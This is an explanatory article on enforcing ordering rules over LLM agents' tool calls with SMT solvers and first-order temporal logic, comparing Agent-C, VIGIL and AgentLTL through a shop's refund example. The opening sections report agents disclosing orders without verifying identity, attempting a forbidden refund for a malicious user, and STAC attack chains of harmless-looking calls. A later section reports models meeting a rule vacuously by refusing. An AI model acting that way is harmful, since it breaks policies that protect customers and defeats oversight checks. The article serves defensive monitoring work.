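# Using SMT solvers to check LLM agent actions against first-order logic specifications during generation

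## Tool-using agents, rules about order, and what an SMT solver does

A large language model (LLM) only produces text, but an LLM agent is a program that connects the model to tools, which are functions that do things like search a customer database, send an email, move money or run a command. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured piece of text with the function's name and arguments, and the surrounding software runs the function. Companies that deploy agents have rules for using these tools. Many of the rules concern the order of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening that customer's purchase record. One way to enforce the rules is to translate them into first-order logic, which can express "for every" and "there exists", and check them with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If the solver runs while the agent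 works, the software can reject a call before running it.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs and outputs, and the model chooses when to call them. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, and the model answers with one or more calls. The application runs every call itself and sends the outputs back with the conversation so far. This repeats until the model's answer contains no call.

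*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one round of this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to `README.md`. The model emits a call to the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

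*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a system named Agent-C, describes the loop more formally. It splits the loop into five steps: infer (the model writes), invoke (the software extracts a call from the text), execute (the tool runs), feedback (the output goes into the prompt) and terminate. Only the execute step changes the tools' data. Before that step, a refund is only text, and discarding it wastes only the computation that produced it.

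A checker records each tool call as an event, which contains the tool's name, the arguments, the output and any state the checker read just before the call, such as who owns the order. The ordered list of events in one run is the trace. While the run is still going, the checker has only a partial trace.

### How permitted calls add up to a violation

Take a shop whose customer service agent has four tools:

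- `find_user(email)` returns the account that belongs to an email address.
- `get_order(id)` returns the contents of an order.
- `refund(id, method)` pays the money for an order back to a payment method.
- `log_refund(id)` enters the refund in the shop's books.

The shop has two rules. Under Rule 1, the agent may open an order only after it has identified the order's owner. Under Rule 2, the agent must later log every refund.

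Suppose that order 51 belongs to Ana. Here are two possible traces, with the outputs left out:

```
Trace A: find_user(ana@example.com), get_order(51),
         refund(51, card), log_refund(51)

Trace B: get_order(51), find_user(ana@example.com),
         refund(51, card)
```

Trace A follows both rules and Trace B breaks both, but every call in Trace B also occurs in Trace A with the same arguments. A filter that checks one call at a time must give `get_order(51)` the same verdict in both traces, so it either blocks a permitted call in Trace A or allows a violation in Trace B. Checking the order of the tool names isn't enough either, because Rule 1 also depends on the data in the calls. If the agent looks up Ben's address and then opens Ana's order, `find_user` comes before `get_order` but identifies the wrong person.

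Kamath and colleagues observed this failure in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A user named Sofia Li wanted to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent opened the order and disclosed its details without first verifying the user's identity, even though it was supervised by DynaGuard, a second language model that judges an agent's output against written policies. Stating the rule in the prompt also failed in another of their tests. A malicious user asked for a refund to a PayPal account for a credit card purchase, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions included the policy against it.

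In other cases the violation is a missing call. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a solver-based monitor of the same name, describes an agent that processes dashcam video for a self-driving system. The agent estimated the camera's own motion, skipped the step that validates the estimate, and passed it to a tool that marks moving objects. Every call was well formed, none looked wrong on its own, and the final output passed its format check. But the agent had broken a rule that required every such intermediate result to be validated before use.

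Attackers can exploit this. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) discuss STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one. STAC's creators report success rates above 90%. Kekatos and colleagues say that most existing guardrails check the pending call and at most a flag set earlier in the session. They concede that some of these tools keep state, and that a developer can make them check a finite history with enough custom code. That would probably be enough for the shop's two rules. But such code has no common language with an exact meaning, so each application needs its own version, and an auditor has to read the program to learn the policy.

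### Temporal operators and quantifiers

Temporal logic is one such language. It extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to other moments in a sequence, and Amir Pnueli's 1977 paper is the usual reference for its linear form, in which time is a single line of steps. A formula is true or false at a given position in the trace. Three operators carry most rules about agents:

- "always p" is true at a position if p holds there and at every later position.
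- "eventually p" is true if p holds there or at some later position.
- "earlier p" is true if p held at some previous position.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also uses "next p" (p holds at the following position) and "p until q" (q holds at some position, and p holds at every position before it). It uses a variant of the logic for finite traces, which suits agents because their sessions end. On a finite trace, "eventually" means before the trace ends.

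Kekatos and colleagues combine the operators in a rule that a destructive action requires an earlier approval. Written half in words, it reads:

> always, for every a: destructive(a) → earlier approved(a)

The arrow means "if ... then". The rule holds trivially at positions where nothing destructive happens, because the condition on the left is false. If a position contains a deletion, someone must have approved it at an earlier position.

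The phrase "for every a" is a quantifier, as is "there exists". Leaving it out changes the rule. Suppose the agent runs `refund(51, card)`, `refund(52, card)`, `log_refund(52)` and stops. The statement "always, if a refund happens, then eventually a logging happens" is true of this trace, because `log_refund(52)` comes after both refunds. The shop wants the version with a quantifier, "always, for every order id, if a refund of id happens, then eventually a logging of id happens". That version is false of this trace, because the agent never logged the refund of order 51.

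Quantifiers can also range over positions. "Earlier p" means "there exists a position before this one where p holds", and "always p" means "for every position from here on, p holds". This turns a rule with temporal operators into a formula of plain first-order logic, which an SMT solver accepts.

### Safety rules and obligations

Rule 1 and Rule 2 are broken in different ways. In Trace B, the agent broke Rule 1 in its first call by opening order 51 before identifying Ana, and identifying her afterward does not undo the violation. A refund without a log entry does not yet break Rule 2, because the agent can still add the entry later.

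Leslie Lamport described this distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave it the form that the literature still uses. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of program states. A property P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, so a violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P. One of their examples is the "leads-to" property, in which an event of one type must eventually follow every event of another. Rule 2 has this form, and Rule 1 is a safety rule.

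Many practical rules combine safety and liveness. Under a strict reading of "until", the rule "Open no order until a manager approves" requires that no order be opened before approval (safety) and that approval eventually come (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way, as the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Their sequences are infinite, but an agent's run is finite. This matters for Rule 2 because a refund that is still unlogged when the session ends can no longer be logged in time. Xiao and colleagues mark a rule as pending while a required response has not yet come, and as failed if the session ends without it. In finite runs, "obligation" is a better term for this kind of rule than "liveness property".

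In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, because they have no information about future steps. One of his examples forbids sending a message after reading a file. As in the shop example, each operation is acceptable by itself. The monitor has two states, "no file read so far" and "file read". The first state allows sending, but the second has no transition for it, so the monitor terminates a program that tries to send after reading a file. Basin et al. (2012) classify history-dependent access-control policies, such as Rule 1, as safety properties.

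By Schneider's argument, a monitor that must never let a run end in violation of Rule 2 would have to forbid the refund itself, because the run might stop right after `refund(51, card)`. One way around this is a deadline. Schneider notes that "nobody waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, but becomes one with a maximum waiting time. The shop could likewise allow at most two other calls between a refund and its log entry. That is a safety rule, but a run that stops before reaching the limit could leave the refund unlogged without breaking it. A monitor that can add its own actions could write the log entry itself.

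### What an SMT solver takes in and returns

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. It extends a simpler problem, propositional satisfiability, which is to determine whether some choice of values makes a formula true when the formula consists of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not". An SMT solver solves the same problem for formulas that also contain numbers, strings and other data, and the "theories" are the rules for each kind of data. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a 2011 introduction by Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner, uses a factory schedule as its running example. The unknowns are the starting times of the tasks, and the conditions are that no machine does two tasks at once and that everything finishes by a certain hour. The solver either finds a timetable that meets these conditions or establishes that none exists.

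The same article contains a formula small enough to solve by hand. Let a be an unknown number:

> not (a ≥ 3), and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)

The solver first replaces each comparison with a true/false variable. With p for "a ≥ 3" and q for "a ≥ 5", the formula becomes "not p, and (p or q)". A search over true and false values finds that p = false and q = true satisfies this. A specialised arithmetic procedure then checks whether any number a fits those values. None does, because a would have to be less than 3 and at least 5. The solver therefore adds the rule that any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3, or "p or not q" in symbols, and searches again. This time "not p" makes p false, so "p or q" requires q to be true, while "p or not q" requires q to be false. No assignment satisfies all three conditions, so the answer is UNSAT, meaning that no value of a makes the formula true.

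Replacing "a ≥ 5" with "a ≥ 1" changes the answer to SAT. The solver can then return a satisfying assignment, such as a = 2, as evidence. After an UNSAT answer, it can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the conditions that cannot all be true together. If the original formula had also included the condition "b = 7", a core could omit it because b is not involved in the conflict. For someone debugging a set of twenty rules, the core is often the more useful output.

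The third answer, "unknown", means that the solver reached no verdict, and it is not a weak form of either of the others. A Haskell package on Hackage for SMT-LIB, the shared input language for these solvers, lists three possible reasons: the solver's procedure is incomplete for the formula, it ran out of memory, or it ran out of time. Quantifiers are a common cause of "unknown" because no algorithm decides every formula of first-order logic. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines the language's commands, including those that check satisfiability and retrieve assignments or cores, so a developer can in principle write the conditions once and try them on several solvers.

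For an agent, the conditions are the rules, the events so far and the proposed call, and the unknown is the rest of the run. The solver returns SAT if some continuation satisfies every rule, and UNSAT if none does. Opening Ana's order before identifying her gives UNSAT. Proposing a refund after the proper steps gives SAT, because a continuation that includes `log_refund(51)` satisfies every rule.

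### Where the method comes from

Runtime verification, a field much older than LLM agents, checks the trace of a running system against a formal specification. The standard method compiles a temporal formula into an automaton that reads events one by one. Researchers built first-order monitors such as MonPoly and DejaVu for rules that quantify over data. The reference monitor, a trusted component that every sensitive operation must pass through, comes from computer security, as does Schneider's account of what such a component can enforce.

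A language model writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and samples each one from a probability distribution. Constrained decoding excludes tokens that would break a given grammar, such as one for well-formed tool calls, and some versions can also discard tokens already written and sample again. Kamath and colleagues observe that earlier work of this kind dealt with single outputs, not with constraints that span many tool calls.

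Agent-C, published in December 2025, combined work on tool-using agents, rules about order, and SMT solving. Developers write the rules in a small language, the system translates them into first-order logic, and the SMT solver Z3 checks each proposed call during generation. Li and colleagues followed in June 2026 with VIGIL, which also uses a solver but intercepts each call after the model has generated it, as a classical reference monitor would. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues returned to automata with ContrAgent, which compiles its temporal rules in advance and checks each call without querying an SMT solver.

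## Writing a rule about a sequence of tool calls in first-order logic

An SMT solver can check the shop's two rules only if they are written as formulas about a trace, so the developer must first define a trace exactly. Kamath and colleagues write each event as a tuple of four items, which the table lists for each step of Trace A. Ana's account is named `ana`, and a dash means neither rule uses any state for that call.

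| Step | Tool | Arguments | State before the call | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `find_user` | email = ana@example.com | – | `ana` |
| 1 | `get_order` | id = 51 | owner = `ana` | contents of the order |
| 2 | `refund` | id = 51, method = card | – | paid |
| 3 | `log_refund` | id = 51 | – | logged |

A trace is a function from time steps to events. For step 1 of Trace A, the function returns the `get_order` event. The formulas below use short names for the parts of an event:

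- `tool(t)` is the tool that the agent called at step t.
- `id(t)` is the order id in the arguments of that call.
- `out(t)` is the output of the call.
- `owner(t)` is the account that owned order `id(t)` just before the call.

Time steps count calls rather than seconds, so a rule like "log every refund within five minutes" would need each event to include the clock time.

The function assigns an event to every natural number, but a run stops after a few calls. Agent-C therefore adds a special End event and requires that End happens at some step and that every step after it is also End. If a rule requires a later log entry, the entry has to come before End.

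### Turning temporal operators into quantifiers

The symbol ∀t means "for every time step t", and ∃t means "there exists a time step t". *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation* (Zhu, Pu and Vardi, 2019) gives the standard translation of the forward-looking temporal operators into these quantifiers. In the table, `last` is the final step of the trace. The row for "earlier" follows from the definition of that operator.

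| Temporal formula at step t | First-order formula |
|---|---|
| always p | ∀s: t ≤ s ≤ last → p(s) |
| eventually p | ∃s: t ≤ s ≤ last and p(s) |
| next p | ∃s: s = t + 1 and p(s) |
| p until q | ∃s: t ≤ s ≤ last and q(s) and (∀r: t ≤ r < s → p(r)) |
| earlier p | ∃s: s < t and p(s) |

At the last step, "next p" is false whatever p is, because no step follows. A finite trace satisfies a temporal formula if and only if the translated formula is true at step 0. First-order formulas can also be translated back, since temporal logic on finite traces is as expressive as first-order logic on them, according to *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020). That result is about events without data, so it doesn't cover comparisons between arguments and outputs.

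Rule 2 of the shop was "always, for every order id, if a refund of id happens, then eventually a logging of id happens". Translating it takes three steps:

1. "Always" becomes ∀t.
2. "Eventually" becomes ∃s with s ≥ t. One event can't be both a refund and a log entry, so s > t says the same thing.
3. The quantifier over order ids disappears. A refund event contains exactly one id, so the formula can use `id(t)` directly.

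Rule 1 has the same shape but looks backward:

```
Rule 1:  ∀t: tool(t) = get_order →
             ∃s: s < t and tool(s) = find_user and out(s) = owner(t)

Rule 2:  ∀t: tool(t) = refund →
             ∃s: s > t and tool(s) = log_refund and id(s) = id(t)
```

In Trace A, the agent opens order 51 at step 1. Step 0 is a `find_user` call whose output, `ana`, equals the order's owner, so Rule 1 holds. In Trace B, the agent opens the order at step 0 and no earlier step exists, so Rule 1 fails. If the agent looks up Ben and then opens Ana's order, an earlier `find_user` call exists, but its output is Ben's account, which does not equal the order's owner, so Rule 1 fails.

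The formula for Rule 2 does not count refunds or log entries. If the agent refunds order 51 twice and then logs it once, the rule still holds because both refunds have a later log entry with the right id. A shop that wants one entry per refund would have to give each refund its own number and compare those numbers.

### Agent-C's five predicates

Agent-C's rule language replaces the quantifiers with five predicates. Here P and Q are tools, c is a condition on the call to P, and d is a condition that can compare the two calls:

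```
Forall(P, c)         ∀t: tool(t) = P → c(t)

Exists(P, c)         ∃t: tool(t) = P and c(t)

Before(P, c, Q, d)   ∀t: (tool(t) = P and c(t)) →
                         ∃s: s < t and tool(s) = Q and d(s, t)

After(P, c, Q, d)    ∀t: (tool(t) = P and c(t)) →
                         ∃s: s > t and tool(s) = Q and d(s, t)

Seq(P, c, Q, d)      ∃t: tool(t) = P and c(t) and
                         ∃s: s > t and tool(s) = Q and d(s, t)
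```

The shop's rules are one Before and one After:

```
Before(get_order(id=o), True,
       f:find_user(email=.*), output(f) == state(owner(o)))

After(refund(id=a, method=.*), True,
      log_refund(id=b), a == b)
```

The pattern `.*` accepts any value, and `f:` names the earlier call so that the condition can refer to its output. `True` makes the rule apply to every call of the first tool, and replacing it with a condition narrows the rule. For example, if the variable `m` holds the refund method, the condition `m == "card"` would require a log entry only for card refunds.

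Forall restricts the arguments of a single tool. One example from Kamath and colleagues forbids passing the path `/root` to `rm`, a command that deletes files. Exists requires a certain call to happen at some point. Negation links the two, since "no call to P satisfies c" means the same as "every call to P satisfies not c".

Seq requires a pair of calls to happen in order. Negating it forbids the pair, which is often more useful. Schneider's policy against sending a message after reading a file becomes `not Seq(read, True, send, True)`. A ban on refunding the same order twice becomes `not Seq(refund(id=a, method=.*), True, refund(id=b, method=.*), a == b)`. Similarly, the retail policy in τ-bench allows the agent to call the tools for exchanging or modifying an order only once.

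### Reading facts that are not in the trace

Rule 1 depends on who owns the order, but the earlier events might not contain this information. In the shop, `get_order` is the tool that would reveal an order's contents, and Rule 1 restricts calls to it, so the checker needs another way to find the owner.

In Agent-C, tool developers supply state projection functions. Each takes the tools' current data and the arguments of the proposed call, and returns one value without changing anything. For τ-bench, these include one that returns an order's owner, one that returns its status, and one that checks whether a payment method is the one used for the purchase. Agent-C determines from the specification which functions each tool needs. When the model proposes a call, the system runs those functions and stores the results in the event.

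The τ-bench rule for opening an order shows how such values enter a formula. Before a call to `get_order_details`, the agent must have called `find_user_id_by_email`, and three conditions must hold:

- The output of the lookup is not the error "user not found".
- The output equals the owner of the order.
- The order exists.

The rule needs the other two conditions as well as the equation in the middle. If the lookup and the owner function ever returned the same error text, a failed lookup followed by a request for a nonexistent order would satisfy the equation.

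It's easy to lose part of a policy in this step. τ-bench allows refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues print a condition that accepts a payment method if it matches the original one or if its id contains `gift_card`. The second half checks the text of the id, but not whether the card exists.

### Values that do not exist yet

When the model proposes a call at step t, the checker has the outputs of all earlier calls and can read the current state. It does not have the output of the proposed call or any information about later calls. Rule 1 uses `out(s)` for an earlier step and `owner(t)` for the current one, so both values are available.

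Agent-C does not let the shop strengthen Rule 2 by requiring the later `log_refund` call to return "logged". The solver looks for some continuation of the run that satisfies the rules, so it could choose "logged" as the future call's output. After may therefore compare only arguments, while Before may use the earlier call's output and the current state.

Negation can bring in future values less visibly. Here is the negation of Rule 1:

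```
not Rule 1:  ∃t: tool(t) = get_order and
                 ∀s: s < t →
                     not (tool(s) = find_user and out(s) = owner(t))
```

Rule 1 applies to the steps before each opened order. Its negation requires that at some step the agent open an order whose owner it has not identified. If that hasn't happened yet, it must happen later for the negation to hold, and `owner(t)` is then the state before a call that the model has not yet proposed. Nobody would write the negation as a rule on its own, but it can occur inside a larger rule, because "if Rule 1 holds, then X" means "not Rule 1, or X".

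To find such cases, Kamath and colleagues push every "not" inward until it is directly in front of a predicate. They then reject a specification if a negated Before or a plain Seq refers to state or outputs. A plain Seq has the same problem as a negated Before because it requires a pair of calls to exist, and that pair may not have occurred yet.

### What the rules cannot express

Agent-C's language cannot express "in the very next step", although first-order logic can, as s = t + 1. This limit also rules out the deadline from the shop example, which allows at most two other calls between a refund and its log entry. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge the limit and add that new predicates could remove it.

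The language in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does include "next". It also has predicates for the number of calls to a tool and for the number of steps between the first call to one tool and the next call to another. The system evaluates the formulas with its own program and lets developers add conditions written as ordinary code.

A second limit of Agent-C concerns three or more calls. Each predicate relates at most two steps, and the grammar does not allow one temporal predicate inside the condition of another. To require P, then P′, then P″, Kamath and colleagues join three Seq predicates with "and", one for each pair. But their own formulas show that this is too weak. Suppose the shop wants to see an identification, a refund and a log entry in that order, and the agent produces this trace:

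```
refund(51, card), find_user(ana@example.com),
log_refund(51), refund(51, card)
```

Three Seq predicates, one for each pair of calls, can all be true of a trace that never contains an identification, a refund and a log entry in that order. Here, an identification comes before a refund (steps 1 and 3), a refund comes before a log entry (steps 0 and 2), and an identification comes before a log entry (steps 1 and 2). The first two predicates are true because of different refunds. Requiring equal order ids does not help, because both refunds are for order 51. A correct formula needs all three steps under one set of quantifiers, ∃r, s, t with r < s < t. AgentLTL has a predicate that takes a list of tools and checks for calls to them in order.

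Kamath and colleagues point out that joining Before predicates causes the opposite problem. Suppose one rule requires a confirmation before every refund, and another requires an identification before every confirmation. Together they enforce the right order for refunds, but they also forbid an agent from confirming something unrelated, such as a newsletter subscription, before it has identified the customer.

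First-order logic is strictly weaker than regular expressions on finite traces, so it cannot express some rules, such as the textbook example of an even count. If a tool switches sales on and off, no first-order formula can express "the agent calls the switch an even number of times", although a two-state automaton can track it. Elkoussy and Perez add that formulas about one trace cannot express rules that compare several runs, such as "identical complaints get identical refunds" when the shop handles each complaint in a separate run.

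In practice, a more common obstacle is that some rules depend on facts that are not tool calls. τ-bench requires the customer's explicit "yes" before the agent changes an order, but a "yes" in the chat does not create an event. Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which only records the approval, so that a Before rule can require it. Because the agent makes this call itself, the event shows only that the model reported an approval. Other parts of the τ-bench policy, such as the ban on subjective recommendations, concern only the text the agent writes, so there is no event for a rule to refer to.

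### VIGIL's policy forms

Li and colleagues use different building blocks in VIGIL. Each event contains the action, its named arguments, a status (success or error) and a shortened output. VIGIL first converts calls into common actions, so one rule covers reading a file whether the agent used a shell command or a dedicated tool.

A rule consists of patterns and a form. A pattern selects events by action, arguments, status or output text, and the form says how the selected events must be ordered. There are six forms:

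| Form | Condition on the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| absence(p) | No event matches p. | The agent never refunds in cash. |
| precedence(p, q) | Every p has an earlier q. | Validate a file before releasing it. |
| response(p, q) | Every p has a later q. | Log every refund. |
| bounded response(p, q, n) | Every p has a q among the next n events. | Log every refund within three calls. |
| resolution(p, q) | Every p matches q itself, or a later event matches p or q. | The last saved invoice has no errors. |
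| until(p, q, b) | After p, no b happens before a q. | After a dispute opens, no refund until it closes. |

Bounded response fills the gap in Agent-C. Setting n = 1 requires the response in the very next step, and setting n = 3 expresses the shop's deadline, which allows up to two other calls in between.

In the resolution form, a later p replaces the requirement set by an earlier one, so only the last p counts. For example, let p be "the agent saves an invoice" and q be "the agent saves an invoice and the output reports no errors". The agent may save faulty versions as long as the last one is clean. The response form could not express this, because it would require another clean save after every save, including the last, and no finite run containing a save could satisfy that.

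VIGIL's "until" is weaker than the strict "until" of temporal logic. It forbids refunds while the dispute is open but does not require the dispute to ever close, which makes it a safety rule. A single Agent-C predicate cannot relate the three events in this condition, which are the trigger, the forbidden event and the event that must come between them.

A rule uses a value variable to connect two events to the same object. The shop's Rule 2 becomes a response from "`refund` with id = x" to "`log_refund` with id = x". The argument names may differ, as in the dashcam example, where the rule is a precedence in which the later step has `transform = x` and the earlier validation has `target = x`. The agent passed a motion estimate M to the later step, so x is M, and the rule fails because no earlier event validated M. Validating the final output does not satisfy the rule because that event has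 a different target.

The variable can connect only arguments. A pattern can compare an output with a fixed text but not with a value from another event, and the language has no state functions. Rule 1 compares the output of `find_user` with the owner of an order, so this grammar cannot express it. A developer could require an earlier `find_user` call, but that version would accept the agent that looks up Ben and opens Ana's order. Expressing the full rule would require the software that records the events to add the identified account and the order's owner as arguments.

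VIGIL has a general form for rules that fit none of the six forms. It consists of "always" followed by any combination of patterns with "not", "and", "at some earlier point" and "at some later point". These operators can be nested, so a rule can cover a sequence of three calls, as in "Always, if a log entry happens, then a refund happened earlier, and an identification happened before that refund".

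VIGIL removes the quantifiers from a formula before giving it to the solver. The recorded trace is finite, so "for every event" becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and "there exists an event" becomes a list joined by "or". For example, an agent might produce the trace `refund(51, card)`, `refund(52, card)`, `log_refund(52)`. For the first event, Rule 2 becomes "the second event logs order 51, or the third event logs order 51". Both parts are false, so the rule fails, and the failed condition is the one for the refund that the agent did not log.

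### A rule that holds because nothing happened

Rule 1 begins with "for every t, if the agent opens an order at t". If the agent never opens an order, this condition is false at every step, so the whole formula is vacuously true. An agent that makes no calls satisfies both of the shop's rules.

For Rule 1 this is the right behavior, since a customer who asks about opening hours should not have to identify herself. It is wrong if the developer meant that the identification must happen, and the specification then needs an Exists or a Seq as well. A Seq cannot replace the Before. If the agent identifies Ana, opens her order and then opens Ben's, the Seq is true because one correct pair exists, but the Before is false because the agent opened Ben's order without identifying him first.

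Predicates with the same name can have different meanings. In Agent-C, `Before(get_order, True, find_user, True)` means that `find_user` must come first, and it is true if neither call occurs. In AgentLTL, `Before(find_user, get_order)` lists the tools in the opposite order. It means that the first call to `find_user` comes before the first call to `get_order`, and it is false if either call is missing.

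Elkoussy and Perez found that models could satisfy a rule vacuously by refusing to answer. They asked three models to find functions and classes in 16 Python repositories, under the rule that every identifier, path and number in the answer must appear in some tool output. A stricter prompt then told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. With this prompt, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of all its answers both satisfied the rule and were correct. Most of the improvement in the larger models came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because they name no function or file that could violate it.

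Vacuous truth can also hide a typo. If a developer writes `get_orders` instead of `get_order` as the trigger, the formula is true of every run. VIGIL offers some protection, because it marks a rule as unsupported when it cannot connect the rule's terms to the recorded run.

### An "or" outside the quantifier

Suppose the shop adds a second lookup tool, `find_user_by_name`, and accepts a lookup by either email or name. There are two ways to write the new rule. Let `opens(t)` mean that the agent opens an order at step t. Let `email(s, t)` mean that a lookup by email at step s returned the owner of that order, and let `name(s, t)` mean the same for a lookup by name.

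```
Version 1:  (∀t: opens(t) → ∃s: s < t and email(s, t))
            or
            (∀t: opens(t) → ∃s: s < t and name(s, t))

Version 2:  ∀t: opens(t) →
                ∃s: s < t and (email(s, t) or name(s, t))
```

Both sound like "before opening an order, identify the owner by email or by name". One can derive the difference from the quantifiers, using a run that serves two customers. Order 60 belongs to Ben:

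```
0  find_user(ana@example.com)
1  get_order(51)
2  find_user_by_name(Ben Okoye)
3  get_order(60)
```

The first half of Version 1 fails at step 3, because no lookup by email returned Ben's account. The second half fails at step 1, because no lookup by name came before it. Since both halves are false, Version 1 rejects the run. Version 2 holds, because the lookup at step 0 covers the first order and the lookup at step 2 covers the second. Version 1 puts the "or" outside "for every t", so the same lookup method has to cover every order in the run, while Version 2 allows the method to change from one order to the next.

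Kamath and colleagues wrote their τ-bench rule for `get_user_details`, the tool that returns a customer's profile, in the form of Version 1. It requires either a Before with the lookup by email or a Before with the lookup by name and zip code. The two versions agree here because the τ-bench policy allows only one customer per conversation. Whichever lookup comes before the first access also comes before every later access, and it returned the same account.

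Version 1 does not enforce the one-customer policy, though. It rejects the run with Ana and Ben only because the methods differ, and it would accept the run if the agent had identified both of them by email. A developer who wants that policy for customer profiles can write it separately:

```
not Seq(get_user_details(user_id=a), True,
        get_user_details(user_id=b), a != b)
```

A shop that serves several customers in one run needs Version 2. Agent-C's Before names exactly one earlier tool, so it cannot express Version 2 directly. The simplest fix is to change the tools, for example by merging the two lookups into one that accepts either an email address or a name.

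## Checking a trace that is not finished

Rules 1 and 2 are formulas about a complete trace, but a checker has to judge a proposed call before the run ends. Suppose the shop's agent has identified Ana, opened order 51 and now proposes `refund(51, card)`. Rule 2 requires a log entry for this refund, and the trace does not contain one. Whether the finished trace will satisfy Rule 2 depends on calls that the model has not written yet, so the checker needs a different condition that it can evaluate now.

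The checker could test whether the trace would comply if the run ended right after the refund. Every refund would fail this test, because the log entry can only come afterward, so the shop could never issue one.

The checker could also test whether every possible continuation complies, which is true when the formula "trace → specification" is valid, i.e. true whatever the later events are. Kamath and colleagues reject this test as too strict, because a continuation that breaks a rule may exist without ever happening. In the shop, one always exists, because after any sequence of calls the agent could open a stranger's order without identifying the owner. The test would therefore block every call, even `find_user`. It would also add no protection, since the checker will examine the call that opens the stranger's order if the model ever proposes it.

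Agent-C instead asks whether at least one continuation complies.

### Compliance as satisfiability

Kamath and colleagues define a trace as compliant with a specification if and only if the formula "trace → not specification" is not valid. If that formula were valid, every continuation of the trace would break the specification, so a trace is compliant when at least one continuation satisfies the specification.

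SMT solvers test satisfiability rather than validity, but the conversion is short. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. The negation of "if T, then not S" is "T and S". So the trace is compliant exactly when the solver can satisfy

> trace and specification

The unknowns in this query are the functions `tool`, `id`, `out` and `owner` from the previous section. The trace so far fixes their values at the steps that have happened, and the solver may set their values at all later steps. If the query is UNSAT, the checker should reject the proposed call.

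Agent-C also adds its two requirements on the End event to every query, as axioms:

```
End 1:  ∃t: tool(t) = End
End 2:  ∀t, s: tool(t) = End and s > t → tool(s) = End
```

End 2 rules out events after End. Without it, the solver could place End right after the refund and still satisfy Rule 2 by placing a log entry after End.

End 1 rules out infinite runs. Suppose the shop requires a log entry after every message to a customer, and a message to the customer after every log entry. An agent that alternated between the two forever would satisfy both rules, but in a finite run the last message or log entry is not followed by the other. End 1 therefore correctly leaves the specification with no solution once the agent has sent a message.

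### The running example, one query at a time

When the agent proposes the refund in Trace A, the solver receives this input:

```
Facts:    tool(0) = find_user,  out(0) = ana
          tool(1) = get_order,  id(1) = 51,  owner(1) = ana
          tool(2) = refund,     id(2) = 51
Rules:    Rule 1, Rule 2
Axioms:   End 1, End 2
Unknown:  every event from step 3 on
```

The solver returns SAT. One solution has `log_refund(51)` at step 3 and End from step 4 on. The agent does not have to follow this continuation, and the checker does not need to show it to the model.

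The table lists the queries for two runs. In the first row, the agent starts by opening the order. In the other rows, it follows Trace A but tries to stop before logging the refund. Each query keeps the facts about the calls that have already run.

| Proposed step | New facts | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open order 51 first | tool(0) = `get_order`, owner(0) = `ana` | UNSAT | Rule 1 needs a step before 0. |
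| Identify Ana | tool(0) = `find_user` | SAT | The run could end at step 1. |
| Open order 51 | tool(1) = `get_order`, owner(1) = `ana` | SAT | Step 0 returned `ana`. |
| Refund order 51 | tool(2) = `refund`, id(2) = 51 | SAT | The log entry can still come. |
| End the run | tool(3) = End | UNSAT | No log entry can follow End. |
| Log the refund | tool(3) = `log_refund`, id(3) = 51 | SAT | The refund now has its entry. |
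| End the run | tool(4) = End | SAT | Both rules hold. |

The first attempt to end the run returns UNSAT because no later step can log the refund made at step 2. Rule 2 requires a `log_refund` call at some step s after the refund, but the new fact makes step 3 an End event, and End 2 makes every later step one too. Step s would have to be both a `log_refund` call and an End event, which is impossible. Removing the new fact makes the query satisfiable again, so the agent is allowed to continue but not to end the run at this point.

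In Agent-C, the model signals the end of a run by writing plain text instead of a tool call. The system then adds End to the trace and queries the solver. If the solver returns SAT, the run ends normally and the user receives the text. Otherwise, Agent-C ends the run with a separate error event and an empty output. It does not write the missing log entry, so the refund stays unlogged, but the run does not count as safe.

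In the second row, the agent has only proposed `find_user`, so its output does not exist yet and the solver may assume any output when checking Rule 1. After the call runs, the real output becomes a fact, so if the lookup returned Ben's account, the next query would be UNSAT.

### Four verdicts

Runtime verification has long dealt with unfinished traces, usually by using four verdicts instead of two. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) defines them by whether the rule holds if the trace ends now and whether a continuation can change that. Agent-C has one kind of query for a proposed call and another for ending the run, and these correspond to the verdicts as follows.

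| Verdict on the trace | Holds if the run ends now | A continuation can change this | Trace and rule | Trace, End and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | yes | no | SAT | SAT |
| Currently satisfied | yes | yes | SAT | SAT |
| Currently violated | no | yes | SAT | UNSAT |
| Permanently violated | no | no | UNSAT | UNSAT |

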